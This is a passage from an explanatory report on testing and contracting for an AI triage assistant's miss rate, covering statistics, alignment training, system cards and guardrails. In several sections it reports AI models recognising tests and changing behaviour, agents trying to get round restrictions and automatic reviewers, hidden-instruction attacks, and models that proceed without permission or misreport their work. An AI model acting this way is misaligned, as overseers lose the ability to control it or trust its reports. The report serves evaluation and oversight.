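Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n when n is large. A supplier whose assistant caught 50 out of 50 emergencies has therefore shown only that the assistant misses at most about 1 in 17.

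To support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 emergencies, the assistant must catch 2,995 emergencies without a miss. If the parties allow one miss, the test needs about 4,740 emergencies. A larger test costs more, but it gives a good assistant a better chance of passing.

| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
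|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

An assistant twice as good as the hospital demands would usually fail all three tests. A supplier should therefore not sign merely because it believes its assistant meets the limit. To pass tests of this size reliably, the supplier needs an assistant several times better than the limit requires.

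The parties must also keep to the rule they chose. Suppose the supplier plans a test with 2,995 emergencies, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740. The extension gives an assistant exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%.

Finding the emergencies may be the most expensive part. Only 2% of the hospital's messages describe one, so the hospital would have to draw about 150,000 messages at random to get 2,995 emergencies. If two physicians each spent a minute on every message, they would need 5,000 hours between them. The hospital could save time by starting from the emergencies its nurses recorded, but that would leave out the ones they overlooked, which may be the hardest for the assistant. Physicians should then at least read a random sample of the remaining messages to estimate how many emergencies the records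 omit.

The same arithmetic limits some of the hospital's other plans. The hospital will have received only about 2,000 new emergencies by the contract's six-month retest. Even a perfect result would give a bound of about 1 in 670, so the parties need a different rule for that test. The hospital sees 40 cases of sepsis a year, which could show at best that the assistant misses no more than about 1 in 14.

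Grading errors also weaken the result. If the grader detects only 80% of misses, an assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 emergencies will appear to miss 0.8 in 1,000. The supplier then needs 3,744 emergencies without a recorded miss instead of 2,995. This matters most when software does the grading. The hospital can estimate the share of misses the software fails to detect by having physicians regrade a sample.

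The limit on false alarms is much easier to test because it is far less strict. If the assistant forwarded at most 38 of 1,000 randomly sampled routine messages, that would show that it forwards no more than 5% of such messages overall.

### What a 90% pass mark shows

The Chinese standard for generative services requires at least 90% of test answers to be acceptable. A service with exactly 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 therefore passes. But the lower 95% confidence bound on its true rate is about 88%, so up to about 12% of its answers to such questions could be unsafe.

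Luck largely decides the outcome for a service whose true rate is near the pass mark. A service whose true rate is exactly 90% passes about half the time. One with a true rate of 89% passes about one test in six, and if its provider can try three times with fresh samples, it has a 42% chance of passing at least once. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence in a true rate of at least 90% would have to require about 916 acceptable answers and limit the number of attempts. A service with a true rate of 95% would still meet this stricter mark almost every time.

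Even a precisely measured failure rate on a test does not give the failure rate in use, because test writers deliberately choose difficult or dangerous questions. Suppose the hospital's assistant misses 1 in 25 vaguely worded emergencies and 1 in 5,000 plainly worded ones. On a test in which half the emergencies are vague, it would miss about 1 in 50. If only 2% of real emergencies were vague, it would miss about 1 in 1,000 in use, and if 20% were vague, about 1 in 120. The same assistant could therefore meet the hospital's limit or exceed it eightfold, depending on how patients write.

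Hard questions are still useful for finding faults and comparing versions. The hospital can also use the results to estimate the failure rate in real use if it tests vague and plain messages separately and weights each result by how common that type of message is.

### What can make the bound wrong

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the cases the assistant will handle. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it to another. Patients might write shorter messages once they know that software reads them, or a new form in the portal might prompt them to list symptoms. A bound calculated from last year's messages would not account for either change, however large the test.

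Test cases can also be too similar to count as independent. A patient with chest pain may send five messages in one evening, and an assistant that misreads one is likely to misread the others. To estimate the equivalent number of independent cases, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of messages per patient and r is the correlation between their results. With five messages per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 2,995 messages provide about as much information as 998 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to draw one message per patient. The same problem arises when a supplier asks a language model to produce 3,000 variations on 100 scripted emergencies.

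Repeating the test on the same messages doesn't solve this. Because a model's answers can vary, a supplier might run 300 emergencies ten times each and report 3,000 results. Repetition would show which messages get inconsistent answers, but if none of the 300 patients described a stroke, the results wouldn't show how the assistant handles one. Running 2,995 different emergencies once each gives a fair estimate of the miss rate even if the answers vary.

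A test loses its value if its questions were in the model's training data, or if the supplier adjusted the assistant's instructions until it got them right. If the assistant fails, the contract allows a second attempt, which needs messages that played no part in the correction. The previous 24 months contain about 8,000 emergencies, enough for two separate tests of 2,995 but not for two of 4,740, so the hospital should reserve the second set before the first test begins.

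The assumption that cases are random does not hold for attacks. Suppose a hidden instruction chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the assistant mark an emergency as routine. Someone who tries 1,000 independent instructions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. A claim about attacks should therefore state how hard the testers tried, for example that five specialists with access to the portal found no working attack in two weeks. The hospital would then know how much effort the defences withstood, though not their failure rate.

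### Models that recognise a test

A test also misleads if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use substantially better than chance.

Researchers have also studied whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies with conflicting results. In the first, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, edited the reasoning that models write before answering. Adding or removing remarks about being in a test changed how often the models took covert actions. In the second, Knecht and colleagues (2026)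 made similar edits in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect may therefore depend on the model and the behaviour tested.

In a newer measurement by OpenAI, GPT-5.2 recognised standard tests as tests 99.72% of the time, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*. With a new method that imitates ordinary use, the figure fell to 5.12%, close to the 5.38% of real requests that the model mistook for tests. This is encouraging for anyone who can build tests from real traffic, although the figures are OpenAI's own.

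Developers disagree somewhat about how much test recognition matters for their latest models. Anthropic reported hints of it in Claude Opus 4.8 but only modest effects on the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that test recognition limits what its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra show. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, says Apollo Research found substantially more frequent mentions of being tested in Astra's reasoning than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

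Counting such remarks probably underestimates the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six openly available models. They built a simple detector from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task once as a real user's request and once as part of an evaluation. When the detector compared questions from an honesty benchmark with ordinary chatbot conversations, it ranked the benchmark question as more test-like over 70% of the time in every model, against 50% for guessing.

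Yet the models rarely mentioned a test. A separate judge model found no sign of recognition in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The detector's score for a question also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. Heidari and colleagues caution that benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, and that their results do not establish that models change their behaviour strategically. Even so, a tester who finds no mention of a test in the answers cannot conclude that the model failed to recognise one. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

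Most of this research concerns refusals, honesty and covert behaviour, so it may not apply to triage. The assistant might be more cautious in a test and forward emergencies that it would miss in use. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending real messages, unedited, through the normal portal and adding no instructions that mention a test. It should also compare how often the assistant forwards messages in the test and after launch. If the assistant forwarded 6% of a random sample in the test but only 3% of messages in the first month of use, the hospital should find out why before relying on the bound.

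### Why testing cannot support extremely low rates

Tightening the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the minimum test size from 2,995 emergencies to 29,956, which would take this hospital seven and a half years to collect. Testing a limit of 1 in 1 million would take about 750 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion for software in general. They calculated that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and its users had no earlier evidence about its reliability, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the users would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

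Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

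Other evidence can help, but not enough. If a supplier's ten previous products all met an extremely strict target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at 11 in 12. Even that figure assumes the new product closely resembles the old ones. They found that combining a good record with a long test gives only modestly more confidence than either alone.

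According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard for electronic systems, IEC 61508, also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the software that much. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the hospital wanted only 1 emergency in 1 million to go unnoticed, it would need other safeguards to catch what the assistant misses.

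### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close the assistant came to failing. If it forwards two emergencies, one with a 0.001% chance of a miss and the other with a 40% chance, both count as successes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

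The researchers first estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each test question. They can sometimes calculate this from the model's token probabilities; otherwise they ask the question many times and count the harmful answers. They then take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to this relationship and extend it to estimate the highest probability among many more questions.

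The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and covered several Claude models. Forecasts for the worst of 90,000 questions, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes for this task, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, which is more dangerous because low forecasts give false reassurance.

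The hospital could use the method as an early warning. If the assistant caught 1,000 emergencies but came close to missing several, the method might forecast that a bad failure is likely among the next 10,000. But the forecast may be wrong by a factor of ten, which is the difference between 1 miss in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so it could not prove that the supplier had met its warranty.

The method also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test it on changing patterns of use or on attackers who adapt to the model, and they checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Estimating the probabilities by repetition may also take 100 or more answers to each question.

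### Withholding uncertain answers

Another approach is to have a system answer only when its confidence is high enough. Conformal methods set that threshold using past cases with known answers. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this idea to text generated by language models.

Their program splits an answer into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they find the lowest one that removes every false claim from the answer to each of a set of example questions. If they want 90% of the shortened answers to be entirely correct, they choose a threshold high enough for slightly more than 90% of the examples. This raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were entirely correct from 30% to 80% on biography questions, and from 75% to 95% on a set of mathematics problems.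 The answers kept most of their claims.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning the new case could just as well have been one of the examples. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives each message an urgency score, and the hospital collects 999 past emergencies at random. The hospital then sets the assistant to forward every message that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of these. A new emergency has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring lower than all 999 and being missed.

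This seems to need only a third as many emergencies as the earlier test, but its guarantee is weaker. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an average over all the sets of 999 emergencies the hospital might have drawn. For the set it actually drew, there is a 37% chance that the assistant's true miss rate is above 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident about its own assistant, the hospital would need to set the threshold from 2,995 emergencies, the same number as before. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the assistant could still do much worse on strokes than on heart attacks.

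Later tests show that a threshold can miss its target when the examples used to set it do not match real use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied models that answer from supplied reference texts. When they set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

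*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports, from a study of eight small models, that changing the temperature or numerical precision after setting the threshold could break the guarantee, even when the questions stayed the same. A supplier that switches to a lower precision to save money therefore has to set the threshold again.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes ways to adjust conformal prediction when the mix of groups changes, for example if the hospital began receiving many more messages from older patients. In its test on detecting statements invented by language models, the standard method came close to the target on average, but its results varied more than the new method's. One of the proposed methods has a mathematical guarantee, but only if a second program reliably estimates which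 group each case belongs to.

The threshold also does not ensure that the remaining answers are useful. Chen and colleagues could meet the target again by including enough false claims in the examples, but many more answers then contained no claims at all, and such answers count as correct. Similarly, one past emergency that reads like a request for an appointment could lower the hospital's threshold so far that the assistant forwards most routine messages to the nurse. The hospital must therefore check that it still meets the false-alarm limit whenever it sets a new threshold.

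## What alignment training can deliver against such a claim

The hospital's test measures how often an assistant misses emergencies. The supplier can lower that rate by changing the assistant's instructions and thresholds, but the rate also depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Developers mainly use three kinds of alignment training: learning from people's preferences, learning from written principles, and practising reasoning about a written policy. All three train the model on examples and rely on it to behave similarly in cases the examples don't cover.

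### Learning from people's preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. The developer also applies a penalty of strength β when the model moves too far from its earlier behaviour, because training on the score alone tends to produce answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

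At the optimum of this training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). This multiplier is smaller for an unwanted answer than for a good one, but it is never zero.

Suppose that, before training, the model labels a plainly worded emergency "routine" 10% of the time. If the correct label scores 4.7β higher than "routine", training reduces that rate to 1 in 1,000. For a vaguely worded emergency that the model labelled "routine" 90% of the time before training, the same difference in score leaves a miss rate of about 1 in 13. If the people who compared answers preferred a reassuring reply because they did not recognise the symptoms either, training makes the miss more likely.

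After such training, a developer can truthfully say that people preferred the new answers in a certain share of comparisons. The hospital can learn little about missed emergencies from that figure unless clinicians made the comparisons and the requests resembled its patients' messages.

### Learning from written principles

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many of these human judgements with written principles. The model first learns from revising its own answers according to the principles. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace people's choices in training the reward model. Customers can read the principles, which is an advantage over thousands of unexplained preferences.

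*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, states its aim in nearly the form the hospital wants. The model should comply with a policy with probability at least 1 − ε on every harmful request, and give a safe and helpful answer with probability at least 1 − δ on every harmless one. In triage, ε would correspond to missed emergencies and δ to false alarms.

Their training starts with a strong model that writes requests likely to lead to violations of the policy. Two copies of the model being trained are used, and only the first is given the policy. Training moves the second copy's next-token probabilities towards those of the first, so that it behaves as if it had been given the policy too. No step in this procedure sets or enforces ε, so the researchers have to measure failures afterwards, as with any other method.

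In the largest model trained, which has 14 billion parameters, unsafe answers fell from 47.8% to 4.8% on one set of adversarial requests and from 46.4% to 7.2% on another. They fell to zero on two sets of plainly harmful requests. The model also refused more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and its score on a test of these fell from 96.4 to 90.4. One of the sets with no failures, AdvBench, contains 520 requests. By the arithmetic used for the hospital's test, zero failures in 520 requests is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 170, and that limit applies only to requests of the same kind.

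The principles a model is trained to follow can also be at fault. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 models from four developers. The models diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another, they broke OpenAI's published rules 5 to 13 times as often as in other cases. The researchers traced many of these cases to rules that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. AI judges agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied with the rules.

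A triage assistant could have the same problem. One principle might discourage alarming people without good reason, while another requires urgent advice when someone may be in danger. Both apply to a message about mild chest tightness, and if the written principles do not specify which takes priority, more training will not resolve the conflict.

The supplier might try to secure the promised behaviour through its own written instructions to the model. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about their effects. Some papers reported fewer unsafe outputs, while others found models unsafe for their task despite explicit directions. Several suggested that models follow values built in by their developers more reliably than values defined by a user. A rule such as "send every mention of chest pain to the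 nurse" would count as user-defined.

### Reasoning about a policy before answering

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI has used this to teach models its rules. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes the method. The developer gives a model a request and the relevant policy, and the model writes reasoning that applies the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which can also read the policy, grades the results. The developer then trains the model on the best results with the policy removed from the request, so the model has to recall the rules itself. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning with a grader that checks answers against the policy.

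This approach should carry over to new cases better than the older methods do, because a model that can recall a rule and work through it may handle a request unlike any in its training. The study by Schoen and colleagues, discussed earlier, supports this. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from the user. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training cases, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

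That is a thirtyfold improvement, but it leaves 4 failures in 1,000, and some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. The developer can promise that it trained the model to apply a certain policy, which is a process duty, and can report a failure rate on stated tests. It cannot calculate the failure rate for a hospital's messages from either.

### How well current models keep to their developers' rules

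Training has made harmful responses to single harmful requests rarer in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 97.27% of these requests and Claude Opus 4.1 to 98.76%. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports that the figure had reached 99.78% for Claude Opus 4.5 by November 2025. Failures therefore fell from about 1 in 37 to 1 in 455, although the tests may not have been identical.

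Opus 4.5, the last of these models, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Anthropic found a similar trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic has released several models since, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to its *Announcements*.

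A good score in a developer's report may also depend on instructions that the developer adds to its own product and the supplier doesn't get. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who discuss suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the instructions in claude.ai, its own chat service, while it worked on training later models. A health-software firm that uses the model through an API supplies its own instructions, so it would have to add and test a similar correction itself.

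Developers now test more than how models handle harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concentrates on whether a model that can take actions stays within its limits. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Failure tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a way round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get past an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
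| Attacked off-limits targets planted in very hard security exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed hidden malicious instructions at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI built the tests behind the first two rows after it had finished training Astra, so the improvement is some evidence that the training carries over to new situations. The company made most of these tests difficult on purpose, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. It also warns that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect restrictions elsewhere.

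The last row comes from a test by Gray Swan, a security-testing company, which used 1,810 selected attacks. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of hidden instructions, averaged over single attempts. The two tests used different attacks, and only the Gray Swan figure accounts for an attacker who keeps trying.

### Whether a model succeeds every time

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured whether a model that can do a task does it reliably. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 165 tasks that required research with tools such as a web browser, and 26 simulated customer-service requests. Each model tried every task five times, with the temperature at zero where its developer allowed that setting.

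The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. With five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was low in all 15 models. Overall reliability, which also covers rewording, technical faults and the model's confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

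Rabanser and colleagues tested longer tasks than sorting a message and used only one software set-up for each set of tasks, so their scores don't transfer to triage. Two of their findings are still useful to the hospital's supplier. Many models performed differently when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, which supports the contract's demand for a new test whenever the instructions change. On the research tasks, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures. An assistant with that weakness would often report high confidence when it missed an emergency, so forwarding only its uncertain cases would not catch those misses.

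### How close the medical evidence comes

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, mentioned earlier, is the published test closest to the hospital's case. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and other institutions ran it in January 2026, when the tool used a small reasoning version of GPT-5. Three physicians set the correct level of care for each case. The 52% miss rate comes from 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 of which advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

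Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers wrote up each illness with and without test results, then varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), the tool gave the right advice in all 128 responses.

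The asthma replies show that written reasoning can include the right fact and still lead to the wrong advice. In one reply, the tool identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it. The tool also displayed its crisis message unpredictably. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case listed only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were added.

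A miss rate of 52% is more than 500 times the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the study's emergencies were not a random sample of patients' messages. Variations on two illnesses also provide far less information than 64 separate patients would. The good result on textbook cases does not show that the tool meets the limit. Even if all 128 responses were independent, they would show only that the tool misses at most about 1 in 43 such emergencies.

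The hospital also counts errors differently from the study, because it wants emergencies to reach a nurse, whereas the study required the tool to choose one of four levels of care. If the hospital's assistant used the same levels and forwarded every case it rated as needing a doctor within two days, the nurse would have received all 33 of the wrongly assessed cases. The nurse's queue would be longer, because it would also include cases that really could wait a day.

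Defenders of the tool could add that a normal conversation allows follow-up questions and advice with more caveats than a forced choice does. The researchers expect real use to be no safer, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Both effects are plausible, and only a test on real messages would show which matters more.

Later models have done better on other questions but are still far from the hospital's limit. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses (8%). Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports rates from 10% for ChatGPT to 22% for the Chinese chatbot Doubao. These studies used different cases from the Mount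 Sinai test, so the drop from 52% to 8% doesn't measure progress between models.

Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of insufficiently urgent advice from 2% to 17.2%. The study with the lowest rate may have counted only errors that could cause harm. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious injury caused by the software.

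Developers' own medical scores can't show what share of emergencies a model misses. OpenAI, for example, uses HealthBench, which awards points when an answer meets criteria such as recommending the right action. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the version for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. A supplier that copies such figures into its own documents should check them again before signing.

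### Why training reduces a behaviour without removing it

Wolf and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for caution in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A model's output can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved source and a badly behaved one. Training has made the share of the bad source, α, small but not zero.
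2. The two sources differ statistically. In text typical of the bad source, each sentence is on average e^β times as likely to come from that source as from the good one. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in preference training.)
3. The bad source goes on behaving badly after a prompt made of such text.

A language model continues the text in its prompt, so each sentence more typical of the bad source raises the odds that the model will continue as that source. After n such sentences, the odds are roughly α × e^(βn), where α is the starting odds and β measures how strongly each sentence shifts them. If α is one in a million and β is 1, about 14 sentences make the bad source as likely as the good one. Reducing α to one in a billion raises that to only about 21. Under these premises, some prompt can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible.

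The result depends heavily on its premises. Any model can be written as a mixture in many ways, but whether a real one contains a bad source distinct and persistent enough to meet them is an empirical question. The proof shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker could find it. Checks outside the model may block the prompt or the model's output. Limiting message length might also help, although the theorem does not prove that short prompts are safe.

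Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about prompts chosen to cause misbehaviour, so it does not rule out a supplier achieving, and promising, a low miss rate on ordinary messages.

### Why models state falsehoods and when abstaining helps

Language models can make false statements even when no one is attacking them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces these errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of its training text. The paper compares generating true statements with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any model that generates text can also be used as a judge, by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a judge, minus some correction terms.

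The proof gives a more concrete bound for facts with no pattern behind them, such as strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match its training data well overall and that it does not decline to answer. The proof applies to the model before alignment training, and the researchers stress that false statements are avoidable, since a program could look up known answers and otherwise reply "I don't know".

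"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that later training and testing discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence level t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t at 90%, an error loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

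OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, about a third as many errors as o4-mini. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, but cautions that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use.

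Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in The Conversation in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, and that estimating confidence takes extra computing. The objection is much weaker for the hospital, because its assistant sends the message to a nurse when it abstains.

The harder problem is how confident the assistant would need to be. Suppose it answers a message only if it rates the message at least 99.9% likely to be routine. Even with perfectly accurate ratings, up to 1 in 1,000 of the messages it answers could be an emergency. If it answers 196,000 messages a year, it could miss up to 196 emergencies, while the hospital allows four. To meet that limit, the average risk among the answered messages would have to be about 1 in 49,000. Training can encourage a model to express doubt, but nobody should assume its confidence is that accurate without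 testing it.

### A model that failed its developer's own standard

Developers sometimes find that training has not achieved what they wanted. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off. A model trained to push through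 obstacles may also try to get around limits on its authority.

The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even at a commercial cost. It offers customers less protection than a contractual standard would, because OpenAI sets the standard, runs the tests and decides what counts as passing. Jain described the standard in terms of staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly, which a supplier could not turn into a failure rate.

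OpenAI released the next version seven weeks later and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the card's summary, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had also found them less resistant to some attacks, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers found before release that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely gave a refusal that earlier models had given, and OpenAI restored the refusal after they reported the problem.

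## What checks and limits around the model can add

Training makes missed emergencies rarer but does not eliminate them, so suppliers also use ordinary software, other models and people to check and limit what a model does. These checks support promises of very different strength. A fixed rule can hold every time, but only for something as narrow as whether a phrase is present. A safeguard classifier can support a promise about a measured failure rate. A human reviewer can catch errors that software misses, but how many depends on the reviewer's workload and how the errors appear on the screen.

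### Limits that hold every time

Some limits hold whatever the model produces. The software can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero before it picks the next token. If the software permits only a few labels, the assistant cannot answer "probably fine", and the program that runs the nurse's queue always receives a label it can read. Other limits need only a few lines of ordinary code or an account setting.

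| Limit on the hospital's assistant | What the supplier can promise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepts only the labels "emergency", "routine" and "unclear" | Every label is one of the three | The model picks the wrong one |
| Patients receive only replies that clinicians have written | No reply contains an invented dose | A patient having a heart attack receives the reply about booking appointments |
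| Any message containing a listed phrase, such as "chest pain", goes to the nurse | Every message with a listed phrase reaches the queue | The patient describes the pain in other words |
| Any message without a valid label after one minute goes to the nurse | A crash or a refusal never leaves a message unread | The model answers promptly and wrongly |
| The assistant's account has no permission to delete messages or change prescriptions | The assistant can do neither, even if an attacker's hidden instruction demands it | The same instruction makes it label an emergency as routine |

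The "unclear" label is worth including because a model with only two labels has to pick one even when it would otherwise have written that it could not tell.

The hospital wants every emergency to reach a nurse, but the phrase rule guarantees this only for messages that contain a listed phrase. "It feels as if someone is sitting on me" doesn't contain one, and neither does "chest pian". The rule also forwards "no chest pain since the operation". Clinicians can add phrases and common misspellings, but each addition brings more false alarms, and patients will still use wordings that nobody listed.

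An incomplete list still lowers the reliability the model needs. Suppose 60% of the hospital's emergencies contain a listed phrase. The rule then catches 2,400 of the 4,000 whatever the model does. The hospital's four permitted misses can all come from the other 1,600, so the model may miss 1 in 400 of those. But the test is no smaller, because the supplier would need 1,197 emergencies without a listed phrase to support a limit of 1 in 400, and would have to collect about 3,000 emergencies to find them. The messages without a listed phrase are also likely to be harder for the model to classify.

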